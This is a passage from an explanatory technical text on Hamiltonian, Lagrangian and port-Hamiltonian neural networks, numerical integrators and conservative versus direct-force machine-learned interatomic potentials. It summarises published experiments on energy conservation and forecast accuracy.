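The route describes the calculation, not the physical cause of the fault. This matters in predictive maintenance because companies usually repair machines before they break, as Hamilton and Ali explain, so data on real failures are scarce and many researchers rely on a few public datasets. A network trained on one test rig could learn a frequency that comes from the rig's motor and still score well on data from the same rig. Because the route is readable, an engineer can check for this. For a bearing with a damaged outer ring, the engineer can use the bearing's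 dimensions and speed to calculate how often the balls strike the damage, then compare that rate with the frequency band in the route.

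## Hamiltonian neural networks: computing motion from a learned energy

An Equation Learner has to learn the whole formula for a system's motion. A Hamiltonian neural network only has to learn the system's energy, because the designer supplies the relation between energy and motion. That relation comes from Hamiltonian mechanics, a 19th-century reformulation of Newton's laws.

### Position, momentum and energy

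Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions q and momenta p. For a single object moving in a straight line, momentum is mass times velocity. Every combination of q and p is a point in what physicists call phase space, and as the system moves, the point traces a path. The Hamiltonian H assigns a number to each point, usually the total energy. Hamilton's equations, which the earlier spring example used, then determine the motion:

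dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the energy is H = ½(q² + p²). The term ½p² is the mass's kinetic energy, and ½q² is the spring's potential energy. Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q.

Suppose someone pulls the mass to position 1 and lets go, so that q = 1 and p = 0. The spring pulls it back, and a quarter of a cycle later it passes through the middle with q = 0 and p = −1. All the potential energy has become kinetic energy, and H is still 0.5. In phase space the path is a circle of radius 1, and each lap takes 2π (about 6.28) units of time.

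H is like the height of a landscape over phase space. Its gradient points straight uphill, and Hamilton's equations rotate the gradient by 90 degrees to give the system's velocity. The system therefore moves along a contour line, staying at the same height, and moves faster where the slope is steeper.

### One number out

In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) replaced the formula for H with an ordinary neural network. The program differentiates the network's single output using the same automatic differentiation that computes gradients for training.

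The training data contain no energies. Each example consists of a position, a momentum and how fast both were changing, which the program can estimate from successive measurements. The loss compares the predicted changes with the observed ones:

loss = average of (∂H/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂H/∂q + dp/dt)²

For comparison, Greydanus and colleagues trained a direct model, a network of similar size that maps the same inputs straight to dq/dt and dp/dt.

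The extra differentiation makes a Hamiltonian network slower than a direct model. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, measured about 2.2 milliseconds per step for a Hamiltonian network on one processor core, 0.8 for a direct model and 0.09 for the exact equations of a pendulum. For a system this simple, the exact equations are the better choice if they are already known.

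### Why the learned energy stays constant

The proof takes one line. By the chain rule, the learned energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · dq/dt + ∂H/∂p · dp/dt

Substituting Hamilton's equations into the time derivative of H gives ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q, which is zero. This holds for any smooth H, so the learned energy is constant along every predicted path, even far from the training data.

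The proof applies to the network's own H. If H differs from the true energy, the predicted motion conserves H instead of the true energy. The proof also doesn't cover other conserved quantities. For example, a planet's orbit conserves angular momentum, but a Hamiltonian network conserves it only as far as training has made H symmetric under rotation. When Kemunto and colleagues simulated such an orbit, the angular momentum drifted by 0.18 in about one and a half orbits with a Hamiltonian network and by 0.76 with a direct model.

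### Two imperfect models of a spring

Comparing two slightly wrong models shows the effect of the guarantee. Suppose a Hamiltonian network has learned the energy ½(1.1q² + p²), so it overestimates the spring's stiffness by 10%. Its equations are dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −1.1q. If the motion starts at q = 1 and p = 0, the learned energy stays at exactly 0.55. The true energy, ½(q² + p²), swings between 0.50 and 0.55 twice per cycle and stays in that range even after a million cycles.

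Suppose a direct model has learned the velocity correctly but has a small error in the force: dp/dt = −q + 0.01p. The true energy then changes at the rate 0.01p², which is never negative. Averaged over a cycle, p² equals the energy, so the energy grows by about 1% per unit of time and reaches about 2.7 times its initial value by time 100.

| | Exact spring | Hamiltonian model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
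| True energy at time 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| True energy at time 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | about 11,000 |
| Position at time 100 | 0.86 | −0.35 | 1.42 |

No Hamiltonian network could make the direct model's mistake. For a system with one position and one momentum, any motion derived from an energy satisfies

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = 0

because both terms are the same second derivative of H with opposite signs. For the direct model the sum is 0.01. Real friction, such as a force of −0.01p, gives −0.01, so the design excludes it too.

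A model can keep its energy constant and still predict the wrong position, as the last row of the table shows. The Hamiltonian model's spring is too stiff, so it oscillates about 5% too fast and is half a cycle ahead by time 64. At time 100, the model's predicted position is further from the truth than the direct model's.

Kemunto and colleagues observed the same pattern in the energy of trained networks. They gave both models of a frictionless pendulum the same data, a similar number of parameters and the same method for stepping through time, and trained each five times. The Hamiltonian network's largest energy error levelled off at about 0.0002 by time 5 and stayed there through time 100, while the direct model's grew throughout, reaching 0.009. With only eight training trajectories, however, the direct model predicted the rates of change more accurately.

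### The numerical integrator

The proof assumes continuous time, but a computer has to move the system forward in steps. The program that does this, the numerical integrator, adds its own error at each step. These errors can build up in a rollout, a long prediction in which each output becomes the next input.

Euler's method, the simplest integrator, treats the velocity and the force as constant during each step. For the spring, each step of length h multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.01, reaching time 100 takes 10,000 steps, and the energy grows 2.7-fold. This error is as large as the faulty direct model's, even though the energy function is correct.

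Greydanus and colleagues avoided this by using a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the motion several times per step, with a strict error tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The leapfrog method, also called Störmer-Verlet, takes less computation. It updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step, and the momentum by another half step. With h = 0.1, ten times longer than in the Euler example, leapfrog keeps the spring's energy between 0.4987 and 0.5 indefinitely. It exactly conserves a slightly different energy, ½(0.9975q² + p²), so its error is like that of the Hamiltonian model with the wrong stiffness.

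The choice of integrator can matter more than the choice of network. *Symplectic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations of a chain of 20 masses joined by springs. A Hamiltonian network trained and run with Euler's method soon lost the periodic motion, while a direct model with the same integrator gave reasonable predictions. A likely reason is that a direct model, unlike a Hamiltonian network, can learn a little artificial friction that cancels the energy Euler's method adds. Running the same trained Hamiltonian network with leapfrog kept its predictions stable for longer, and using leapfrog in training as well improved them substantially.

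*Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026) compares integrators on a learned oscillator with four coordinates. Over 5,000 steps, it reports a largest energy drift of 0.11 with Runge-Kutta and 0.048 with leapfrog. A network combined with an integrator designed to conserve energy exactly drifted by less than 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. A direct model drifted by more than 30,000.

In its simple form, leapfrog behaves well only if the energy is separable, meaning a function of momentum plus a function of position. The pendulum's true energy is separable, but a general network's approximation of it may not be. With one of Kemunto and colleagues' trained networks, leapfrog gave an energy drift of 0.0008 by time 100, compared with 0.0003 for Runge-Kutta.

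Training through an integrator also makes the network learn a perturbed version of the true energy. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) explains that this happens because the network has to compensate for the integrator's errors to fit the data. The perturbation can improve prediction. For three bodies attracting one another, Chen and colleagues' network could predict better than the true energy function used with the same integrator and step size. But anyone who reads the learned energy as a physical measurement will be slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on the step size.

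### The five original experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared their network with the direct model on five tasks. The test error measures how well each model predicts the rates of change at single points. The energy error is the mean squared difference between the true energy and the energy along a rollout. Both errors are in units of 0.001.

| Task | Data | Test error, direct | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, direct | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
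|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 25 training and 25 test trajectories of 30 points | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 25 training and 25 test trajectories of 30 points | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | one recording, the first four-fifths for training | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies in orbit | 200 trajectories of 50 points, 80% for training | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
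| Pendulum in images | 200 trajectories of 100 frames | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

(The paper also mentions 1,000 two-body trajectories; the figure of 200 comes from its description of the training and test sets.)

On the simulated spring, the two models were equally accurate at single points, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 450 times smaller. This fits the example with two imperfect springs, where errors of the same size have different effects as they accumulate. The advantage was much smaller on the simulated pendulum, where the energy error was 25 for the Hamiltonian network, with a spread of 5 between runs, and 42 for the other model, with a spread of 10.

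The two-body task has eight coordinates, two for the position and two for the momentum of each body. It was the only task where the Hamiltonian network was also clearly better at single points, by a factor of about ten. In the trajectory that Greydanus and colleagues plotted, the direct model had completely left the true orbit after one lap, while the Hamiltonian network had only a small error. Over longer times both drifted away from the true orbit, but the Hamiltonian network did so more slowly. In the image task, a second network learned the coordinates from the pixels.

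The real pendulum gave the most informative result. The pendulum, recorded in an earlier study, had a little friction and slowly lost energy, which the Hamiltonian network cannot represent. The network's test error was almost three times the direct model's. Its training error was also higher, at 9.2 against 2.7, which points to a wrong assumption that energy is conserved rather than to overfitting.

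Yet the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 28 times smaller than the direct model's. The real pendulum lost so little energy during the test that a constant was a good approximation, while the direct model's small errors added up to a much larger change. The choice between the two models depends on whether single-step accuracy or long-run energy matters more. A longer test would also shift the trade-off, because the real pendulum would keep losing energy while the Hamiltonian network's prediction stayed roughly constant.

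Greydanus and colleagues also tested both models on a system of three bodies, whose motion is chaotic, and put the results in an appendix because both did poorly. The Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 2,600 times smaller than the direct model's, but it still did not predict the motion accurately. Its average test error was 0.49, against 0.38 for the direct model, although both figures varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

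### Reading the energy surface

The output of a Hamiltonian network has a physical meaning, which is unusual for a neural network. For a system with one position and one momentum, each line on a contour map of H is a path the model predicts. The map shows where the system can rest, which motions repeat, and how much energy it takes to switch from one kind of motion to another.

Kemunto and colleagues compared the learned map for the pendulum with the true one. After they removed the constant offset, the typical difference was 0.01% of the range of energies in the region. The offset has no effect on the motion, because Hamilton's equations use only the slopes of H. Doubling every energy would double those slopes, and therefore the speed of the motion.

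A person can also use the learned energy function H to change a prediction. Greydanus and colleagues increased the energy of their image-based pendulum by moving its state along the gradient of H, then let it swing again from there. This lets a person predict, for example, what would have happened after a push.

A map of the learned energy can look accurate and still give the wrong motion. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, point out that the error in the predicted motion is the slope of the error in the energy. Suppose the learned energy of the spring is off by 0.001 × sin(100q). The error is never more than 0.001, too small to see on a plot, but it changes the force by up to 0.1, a tenth of the largest force in the spring example. Ordinary networks are prone to such errors because they learn the broad features of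 a function before the fine ones. The slopes of the energy surface therefore need checking as well as its height. In Kemunto and colleagues' pendulum, which has a smooth energy, the slopes were off by only about 0.04%.

The learned energy is also hard to inspect for larger systems. The energy of two orbiting bodies depends on eight coordinates, too many to plot at once, so a person has to look at slices in which most coordinates are fixed. Outside the range of the training data, nothing constrains the learned energy to match the real energy.

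Kemunto and colleagues' pendulum network has 8,577 parameters, none of which stands for a mass, a length or the strength of gravity. A person can see from the surface that H is higher at one point than at another, and can follow exactly how Hamilton's equations turn that difference into motion, but cannot see how the network computed either value.

### Separate kinetic and potential energy

A designer can make more of the model readable by splitting the energy into parts. Many systems have a separable energy, H = K(p) + V(q), with kinetic energy K and potential energy V. Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, compared three ways of using this knowledge:

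- **In the structure.** One small network receives only the positions and another only the momenta. The program adds their outputs, so the energy is always separable.
- **In the loss.** A single network receives everything, and training penalizes any interaction between position and momentum, measured by the second derivative ∂²H/∂q∂p.
- **In the data.** If the energy is separable, the velocity depends only on p and the force only on q. Two observations, (q₁, p₁) and (q₂, p₂), therefore reveal the motion at (q₁, p₂) and (q₂, p₁) as well, and the program adds these to the training set.

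All three improved on the basic Hamiltonian network, but only the split structure guarantees a separable energy, which leapfrog requires. For the spring, plots of the two outputs should be parabolas whose curvatures give the mass and the stiffness. The split is unique except that a constant can move from one part to the other without affecting the motion.

The guarantee is only useful if the real energy is separable. In a double pendulum, where one arm hangs from the end of another, the kinetic energy depends on the angle between the arms as well as on the momenta. Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2019), in *Symplectic ODE-Net*, allow for this with the form

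H = ½ pᵀ M(q)⁻¹ p + V(q)

The mass matrix M describes how hard it is to accelerate each part of the system, and it can vary with position. One network computes the inverse of M, another computes the potential energy V, and a third models the effect of outside control. The user can therefore inspect the learned masses and potential energy separately.

Li and colleagues divide the energy further, into contributions from small groups of neighbouring parts. In a chain of identical springs, the same small network computes the energy of every spring. They removed features of the design one at a time and found that most of the improvement in accuracy came from the local contributions and the split into kinetic and potential energy. A function for a single spring is also much easier to plot than one for the whole chain.

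### Lagrangian networks: velocities in place of momenta

Hamilton's equations need the right momenta, which are often hard to measure. In a double pendulum, each arm's momentum depends on the angles and velocities of both arms. A camera can record the angles and velocities, but computing the momenta from them requires the masses, which the model is supposed to learn.

Giving a Hamiltonian network velocities instead of momenta can make it fail completely. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) reports a double-pendulum test in which such a network did worse than an ordinary one. The learned H stayed constant, but no function H produces the real motion in those coordinates, so the built-in structure guaranteed wrong predictions.

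Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, use a different function, the Lagrangian L, which for most mechanical systems is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. (These networks also go by "LNN", but they have nothing to do with Logical Neural Networks.) The network takes positions q and velocities v and outputs L. For one coordinate, the acceleration is

acceleration = (∂L/∂q − v · ∂²L/∂q∂v) / (∂²L/∂v²)

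For a spring, L = ½mv² − ½kq², so the formula gives the correct acceleration, −kq/m. With several coordinates, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix. The design conserves an energy that the program can compute from L.

Cranmer and colleagues tested the network on a simulated double pendulum, using training data from 600,000 random starting points. It predicted single accelerations about as well as a direct model, with a loss of 0.073 compared to 0.074. Over 100-step rollouts, its average energy error was 0.4% of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8% for the direct model.

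Dividing by the learned mass makes these networks difficult to train. If the mass is close to zero, even a small force produces an enormous acceleration, and the training gradients become enormous too. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin (2026), in *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks*, found that two of four standard training runs on a double pendulum failed to learn enough for useful rollouts. A penalty on negative masses lowered the average validation error by 96.6%. The penalty encourages positive masses but doesn't guarantee them. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, instead compute the mass matrix with a formula that can only give positive masses.

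A Lagrangian is harder to interpret than an energy because many different Lagrangians describe the same motion. For example, adding q · v to the spring's Lagrangian changes its value almost everywhere but does not change the acceleration. A plot of L could therefore look nothing like the textbook formula even if the network has learned the system perfectly. Cranmer and colleagues call the learned Lagrangian a "black box".

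### When the learned masses are the real ones

Using networks for the mass matrix and the potential energy removes much of this ambiguity, but some remains. A mass of 2 on a spring of stiffness 2 moves exactly like a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, so training on positions and velocities cannot determine which system produced them. Seabourne and Cicirello point out that multiplying all the masses, potential energies and friction forces by the same number leaves the motion of any mechanical system unchanged if no outside forces act on it. The masses in such a model are therefore at best correct relative to one another.

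Known outside forces can determine the scale of the learned energy. For example, if a force of 1 gives a resting mass an acceleration of 0.5, the mass is 2. Seabourne and Cicirello proved that the masses and friction forces are unique, and the potential energy is unique up to an added constant, if the applied forces are known exactly for every position, velocity and acceleration. They warn that training may not find the true values, because real data are noisy and cover only some of these combinations.

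They also tried to replace the learned parts with formulas a person can read. Their network models the forces in a six-joint industrial robot arm, using one part for the masses and potential energy and another for friction. After training, they fitted short polynomials to the masses and potential energy, and a two-term law to the friction at each joint. Each model's score is the share of the variation in the joints' torques that it explains.

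| Model of the robot arm | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Neural networks for all parts | 88.8% |
| Formulas for masses and potential energy, network for friction | 88.4% |
| Formulas for all parts | 81.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | 88.1% |

The formulas are a faithful explanation only if the engineer runs the version that contains them, as with the gates of a converted logic gate network. The polynomials are not the robot's true equations, which Seabourne and Cicirello expected to contain mostly sines and cosines. They chose polynomials because they are faster to compute. The network guaranteed positive masses, but the formulas do not, because the fitting step doesn't enforce this.

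## What built-in conservation laws contribute to prediction

Hamiltonian networks often make better long forecasts than direct models, and the usual explanation is that they conserve energy. The network keeps its learned energy constant, and if training went well, this is close to the true energy, so the true energy stays nearly constant too. A forecast with nearly the right energy cannot spiral outwards or die away, so its positions should stay closer to the true ones. The proof in the previous section establishes only that the learned energy is constant, so the other steps in this explanation need evidence.

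In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the features of these networks separately. Like a direct model, a Hamiltonian network predicts rates of change instead of the next state. It also conserves its learned energy, and its motion is symplectic, meaning it follows from some energy function through Hamilton's equations. Many versions also have second-order structure, in which forces change the velocity and only the velocity changes the position.

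### Energy errors and forecast errors

The test systems were frictionless pendulums. Some were chains of rigid links, described by their angles, and others had spring links, described by Cartesian coordinates. Gruver and colleagues ran each trained model for 20 times the length of its training trajectories and took the geometric mean of the relative error over the run. A few large errors raise this mean less than they raise an ordinary average. For errors of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.03 and the ordinary average is 0.28.

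The Hamiltonian networks forecast better than the direct models and had smaller energy errors. But when Gruver and colleagues plotted energy error against forecast error, both kinds of model fell around the same line, so a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than a direct model with equally accurate forecasts.

Part of this relation is inevitable, because a predicted state close to the true one must also have nearly the right energy. But a prediction can have nearly the right energy and still be far from the true state. The previous section's Hamiltonian model of a spring, for example, kept its energy nearly constant while its position was half a cycle off. If conservation had done the same for the pendulums, the Hamiltonian networks should have had smaller energy errors than direct models with equally poor forecasts, but they did not.

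### Why a constant learned energy can leave the true energy free to change

Training compares only rates of change, which depend on the slopes of the energy surface. Gruver and colleagues point out that small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy. For example, an error of 0.01 in the slope becomes an error of 1 in the energy over a distance of 100. The energy the network has learned can then stay constant while the true energy changes a great deal.

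They also derived a limit on the energy error that applies to any model:

energy error after time T ≤ T × (largest error in the rates of change) × (steepest slope of the true energy)

The limit assumes that the motion stays in a bounded region. Under the same assumption, however, a Hamiltonian network has a limit that does not grow with time. Its energy error is at most the largest slope error times the distance between the starting and current states. For the spring that was 10% too stiff, the slope error is at most 0.1 and the two states are at most 2 apart, so the true energy is off by at most 0.2. The actual error was at most 0.05.

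Conservation should therefore help eventually, as long as the motion stays where the learned slopes are accurate. Kemunto and colleagues saw this in their single pendulum, where the Hamiltonian network's energy error levelled off by time 5. In Gruver and colleagues' experiments, however, the energy errors of both kinds of model grew in proportion to time. Their pendulums have more moving parts, so a run may have to cover much more of the energy surface before the error levels off, or the forecasts may have entered regions where the learned slopes were inaccurate. It is unclear from the paper which of these happened.

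### A penalty for breaking the symplectic structure

A correlation between energy error and forecast error cannot show what causes what, so Gruver and colleagues also changed the models. They trained direct models with an added penalty for motion that no energy function could produce:

penalty = ‖(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF‖²

DF is the table of derivatives of the predicted rates of change, and J is the matrix that turns the gradient of an energy into Hamilton's equations. For one position and one momentum, the penalty measures violations of the same condition that the previous section's direct model of the spring violated by 0.01. If the penalty is zero everywhere, some energy function produces the predicted motion.

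Even at the best setting, the penalty barely affected the long forecasts. Models that violated the condition less did not forecast better, and on some systems they forecast worse.

This is good evidence that symplectic structure does not help a network generalize. It is weaker evidence about the built-in guarantee, because a penalty in the training loss encourages symplectic structure without enforcing it exactly. The spring model's violation of 0.01 would look negligible in a training loss, but it was enough to ruin the long forecast. Approximate symplectic structure did not help over these rollouts, but the experiment did not test whether exact structure would help over much longer ones.

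### Position changes through velocity

Second-order structure explained most of the gain. To give a direct model this structure, the designer writes one of the two equations by hand:

dq/dt = v

dv/dt = A(q, v)

In the second-order model, the network computes only the acceleration A. The first equation, dq/dt = v, is built in, so the model cannot get it wrong. An ordinary direct model has to learn this equation from data, although it is true by definition. If it learns dq/dt = v + 0.01q for the spring, the energy grows by about 1% per unit of time, even if the learned force is perfect.

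A Hamiltonian network gets a similar structure when the designer splits its energy into kinetic and potential terms, as Zhong and colleagues did in Symplectic ODE-Net. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = M(q)⁻¹p, where M is the mass matrix, so forces directly change only the momentum. Gruver and colleagues compared Hamiltonian networks with and without this split, and direct models with and without second-order structure. The structure greatly improved both kinds of model. With it, the direct models came close to the Hamiltonian networks on many systems, although nothing in their design enforced a conservation law.

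The original network of Greydanus and colleagues has no split, so second-order structure cannot explain its much smaller energy error on the simulated spring. Conservation is the natural explanation. But this improvement was in energy error, whereas Gruver and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the predicted states.

Second-order structure also does not prevent every kind of drift. A second-order model could still have the small force error that made the direct model of the spring in the previous section gain energy.

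### Angles and Cartesian coordinates

Hamiltonian networks still did better than second-order direct models on the chain pendulums, but slightly worse on the spring pendulums. Gruver and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinates.

In Cartesian coordinates, the masses are constants, and the energy is about as complicated as the forces. In angular coordinates, it can be much simpler. For two rigid arms of length 1, each with a mass of 1 at its end, the kinetic energy is

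K = (p₁² + 2p₂² − 2p₁p₂ cos d) / (2 + 2 sin² d)

where d is the difference between the two angles. The equations of motion contain the derivative of K with respect to d:

p₁p₂ sin d / (1 + sin² d) − (p₁² + 2p₂² − 2p₁p₂ cos d) sin d cos d / (1 + sin² d)²

A Hamiltonian network learns the shorter function and gets the longer one by automatic differentiation, while a direct model has to learn the longer one from data. On this account, the Hamiltonian network has an advantage because its function is easier to learn. That would also explain why the symplectic penalty brought no benefit, since a penalized direct model still has to learn the longer function.

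The pattern did not hold for a pendulum swinging over magnets or for a rotor, where the plain direct model beat both of the more structured models. Gruver and colleagues suspect that Hamiltonian networks are hard to train on such systems.

### Friction, motors and contacts

Most machines exchange energy with their surroundings. A Hamiltonian network can allow for this with a forcing term:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + g(q, p)·u

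Here u is an outside control, such as the current to a motor, and a network learns g, the effect of u. To model friction, the designer can hold u constant and let g depend on the momentum. The network still learns an energy, but its predictions no longer have to conserve that energy.

Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulums and compared three designs. The Hamiltonian network without a forcing term fitted the data poorly, while Symplectic ODE-Net, which includes one, fitted it well. The second-order direct model was about as accurate as Symplectic ODE-Net and used a fraction of the parameters and computation.

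Friction also makes conservation less important, because it removes some of the energy that a model's errors add. Suppose the true friction force on the spring is −0.1p and the model has the same error as before, +0.01p. The model's friction is then −0.09p, so its oscillation still dies away, but about 10% too slowly. Without friction, the same error would make the energy grow without limit.

The team also tested the models on simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in control research. These robots have motors, and their feet hit the ground. The models trained on 40,000 two-step sequences and forecast 200 steps. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain direct models on every robot because they had trouble fitting even the training data. The second-order direct models did best.

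#### Port-Hamiltonian networks

Port-Hamiltonian networks build the flow of energy into the equations:

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + G·u

The state x contains the positions and momenta. J moves energy around inside the system, R removes it through friction, and G·u adds or removes it through outside controls, the "ports". By the chain rule, the learned energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ J ∇H − ∇Hᵀ R ∇H + ∇Hᵀ G·u

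The first term is zero because J is antisymmetric. The designer restricts R to matrices that make the friction term zero or negative, for example by computing R as a matrix times its own transpose. The learned energy can therefore rise only through the ports. For a spring with friction of 0.1, the energy falls at the rate 0.1p².

The guarantee again applies to the learned energy. *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) uses separate networks for the masses, potential energy, friction and effect of controls. It warns that the learned energy can have the wrong scale when the training data contain no momenta.

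Some designers add a stronger guarantee. In 2025 Roth and colleagues published a port-Hamiltonian network whose energy has a single lowest point, so every motion without outside control ends there. This suits a pendulum with friction, but not a bent strip of metal that can come to rest on either side. Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give a similar example with the energy ½p² + ¼(q² − 1)², which has low points at q = 1 and q = −1. Roth and colleagues' network learned only one of these points.

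Heilig and colleagues give each resting state its own function, which is never negative and is zero at that state. They multiply these functions together, so the product is zero at every intended resting state. The table shows each model's average error in the rates of change on test data.

| System | Plain direct model | One resting state | Several resting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal resting states | 0.0039 | 0.0883 | 0.0009 |
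| Two unequal resting states | 0.0065 | 0.0640 | 0.0034 |
| Pendulum over four magnets | 0.0152 | 0.0842 | 0.0248 |

On the first system, the network with the wrong guarantee had more than 20 times the error of a model with no guarantee. The new design was the most accurate on both systems with two resting states, but it was less accurate than the plain model on the magnets. Gruver and colleagues' structured models also did worse than a plain model on their magnet pendulum.

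Heilig and colleagues also gave their network the number of resting states in advance and started training from roughly their correct positions. The network splits its energy into kinetic and potential parts, and they did not compare it with a second-order direct model. Its gain in accuracy could therefore come from the split, the resting states or both.

The same question arises for *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026), which handles random disturbances. The paper reports that, on three noisy oscillators, these networks' long forecasts were about ten times as accurate as an ordinary network's. But in these experiments the designers gave their networks J in advance, and the ordinary network had no comparable information.

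### Forces between atoms

Simulations of atoms provide the strongest evidence that conservation matters. To simulate a liquid or a crystal, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate their results.

The network can predict the energy of the whole arrangement, and the program then computes the forces as negative gradients of that energy. These forces are conservative, meaning that their total work around any closed loop is zero. The network can instead predict the forces directly, which avoids the differentiation but does not guarantee that the forces are conservative.

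With either type of force, the simulation program moves each atom according to its velocity. A direct-force model therefore already has the second-order structure that explained most of the gain on the pendulums, and comparing the two types of force comes close to testing what conservation adds to that structure.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, made this comparison, mainly on liquid water. They measured how far forces are from being conservative with the Jacobian, a table of how each force component changes when each coordinate changes. For conservative forces the table is symmetric. Their measure is

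λ = (size of the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian) / (size of the whole Jacobian)

It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative component.

Even a small λ can change the energy noticeably. Suppose a particle moves in a plane under the force (−x + 0.01y, −y − 0.01x), a spring-like pull towards the centre with a slight sideways push (λ = 0.01). On a clockwise circle of radius 1, the push does work of 2π × 0.01, or about 0.063, on every lap. A particle of mass 1 on this orbit starts with a total energy of 1, so it gains about 6% of that energy per lap.

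The direct-force models had λ values between 0.004 and 0.032 on water. The lowest value came from a version of PET, a network that Bigi and colleagues trained in both a conservative and a direct form. ORB, a general-purpose model trained on many materials, had 0.015. These values are averages, and for atoms more than about 6 ångströms apart, the antisymmetric part was about as large as the whole interaction. This may most affect motions that involve many distant molecules.

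#### Water that heats itself

Computing forces from an energy typically takes two to three times as long as predicting them directly. For 192 atoms, the conservative PET model took 19.4 milliseconds per step and the direct one took 8.6.

In a simulation of isolated water, the temperature should fluctuate around a constant value, and with the conservative PET model it did. With the direct version of PET, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and with ORB it heated up about ten times as fast. Bigi and colleagues call direct-force models "entirely useless" for constant-energy simulations.

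Many simulations use a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. It can remove the excess heat, but it also interferes with the atoms' motion. The table shows how far the temperature exceeds the 300-kelvin target with a thermostat that acts on each atom. A shorter time constant means a stronger thermostat.

| Time constant | Excess, direct PET | Excess, ORB | Diffusion in the PET simulation |
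|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 femtoseconds | 12.8 K | 51.0 K | slightly too fast |
| 100 femtoseconds | 1.4 K | 4.2 K | about 1.5 times slower |
| 10 femtoseconds | 0.1 K | 0.4 K | about 5 times slower |

A thermostat strong enough to control the temperature slows the molecules so much that the simulation needs far more steps to sample the liquid. These extra steps cancel out the computing time saved by predicting forces directly.

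A gentler thermostat rescales all velocities together and barely disturbs the motion. With ORB, it held the average temperature within about one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, a failure that can't be seen from the average alone.

#### Searching for a stable arrangement

Chemists also use forces to find stable arrangements of atoms, by moving the atoms until the forces vanish. Non-conservative forces can keep pushing the atoms around a loop. The table shows how often this search succeeded within 1,000 steps, under strict criteria.

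| Model | Forces | Single water molecules | Liquid water |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | conservative | 83% | 58% |
| PET | direct | 75% | 52% |
| SOAP-BPNN | conservative | 91% | 59% |
| SOAP-BPNN | direct | 79% | 0% |
| MACE | conservative | 94% | 83% |
| SevenNet | conservative | 81% | 88% |
| ORB | direct | 69% | 9% |

The matched pairs are the fairest comparison, because the general-purpose models in the last three rows differ in much more than how they compute forces. The accurate PET network did only a few percentage points worse with direct forces. The direct version of SOAP-BPNN, an older design with much larger force errors, failed every time on liquid water.

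Even the matched pairs differ in effective range as well as in conservation. When a program differentiates the total energy, the force on an atom also depends on the surroundings of its neighbours, so the conservative model effectively uses information from farther away. Giving both PET versions one more layer, which extends their range, cut the direct model's force error from 32.8 to 24.3 (in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) but the conservative model's only from 20.8 to 18.6. Range therefore explains some of the difference in accuracy. It does not explain the steady heating, because forces that are the exact gradient of a fixed energy cannot do net work around a loop, whatever the model's range.

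### Similar test errors, different simulations

*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the eSEN network that differ in one design choice at a time. The researchers measured force errors on a test set of inorganic materials and then ran 100-picosecond simulations.

| Version of eSEN | Force error | Energy conserved in simulation |
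|---|---|---|
| Standard, forces from the energy | 43.96 | yes |
| Forces predicted directly | 43.62 | no |
| Limit on the number of neighbours | 44.11 | no |
| No smoothing at the cutoff distance | 44.69 | no |

The direct version had the lowest force error of the four, but its energy still drifted, so measuring error on a test set cannot replace running a long simulation.

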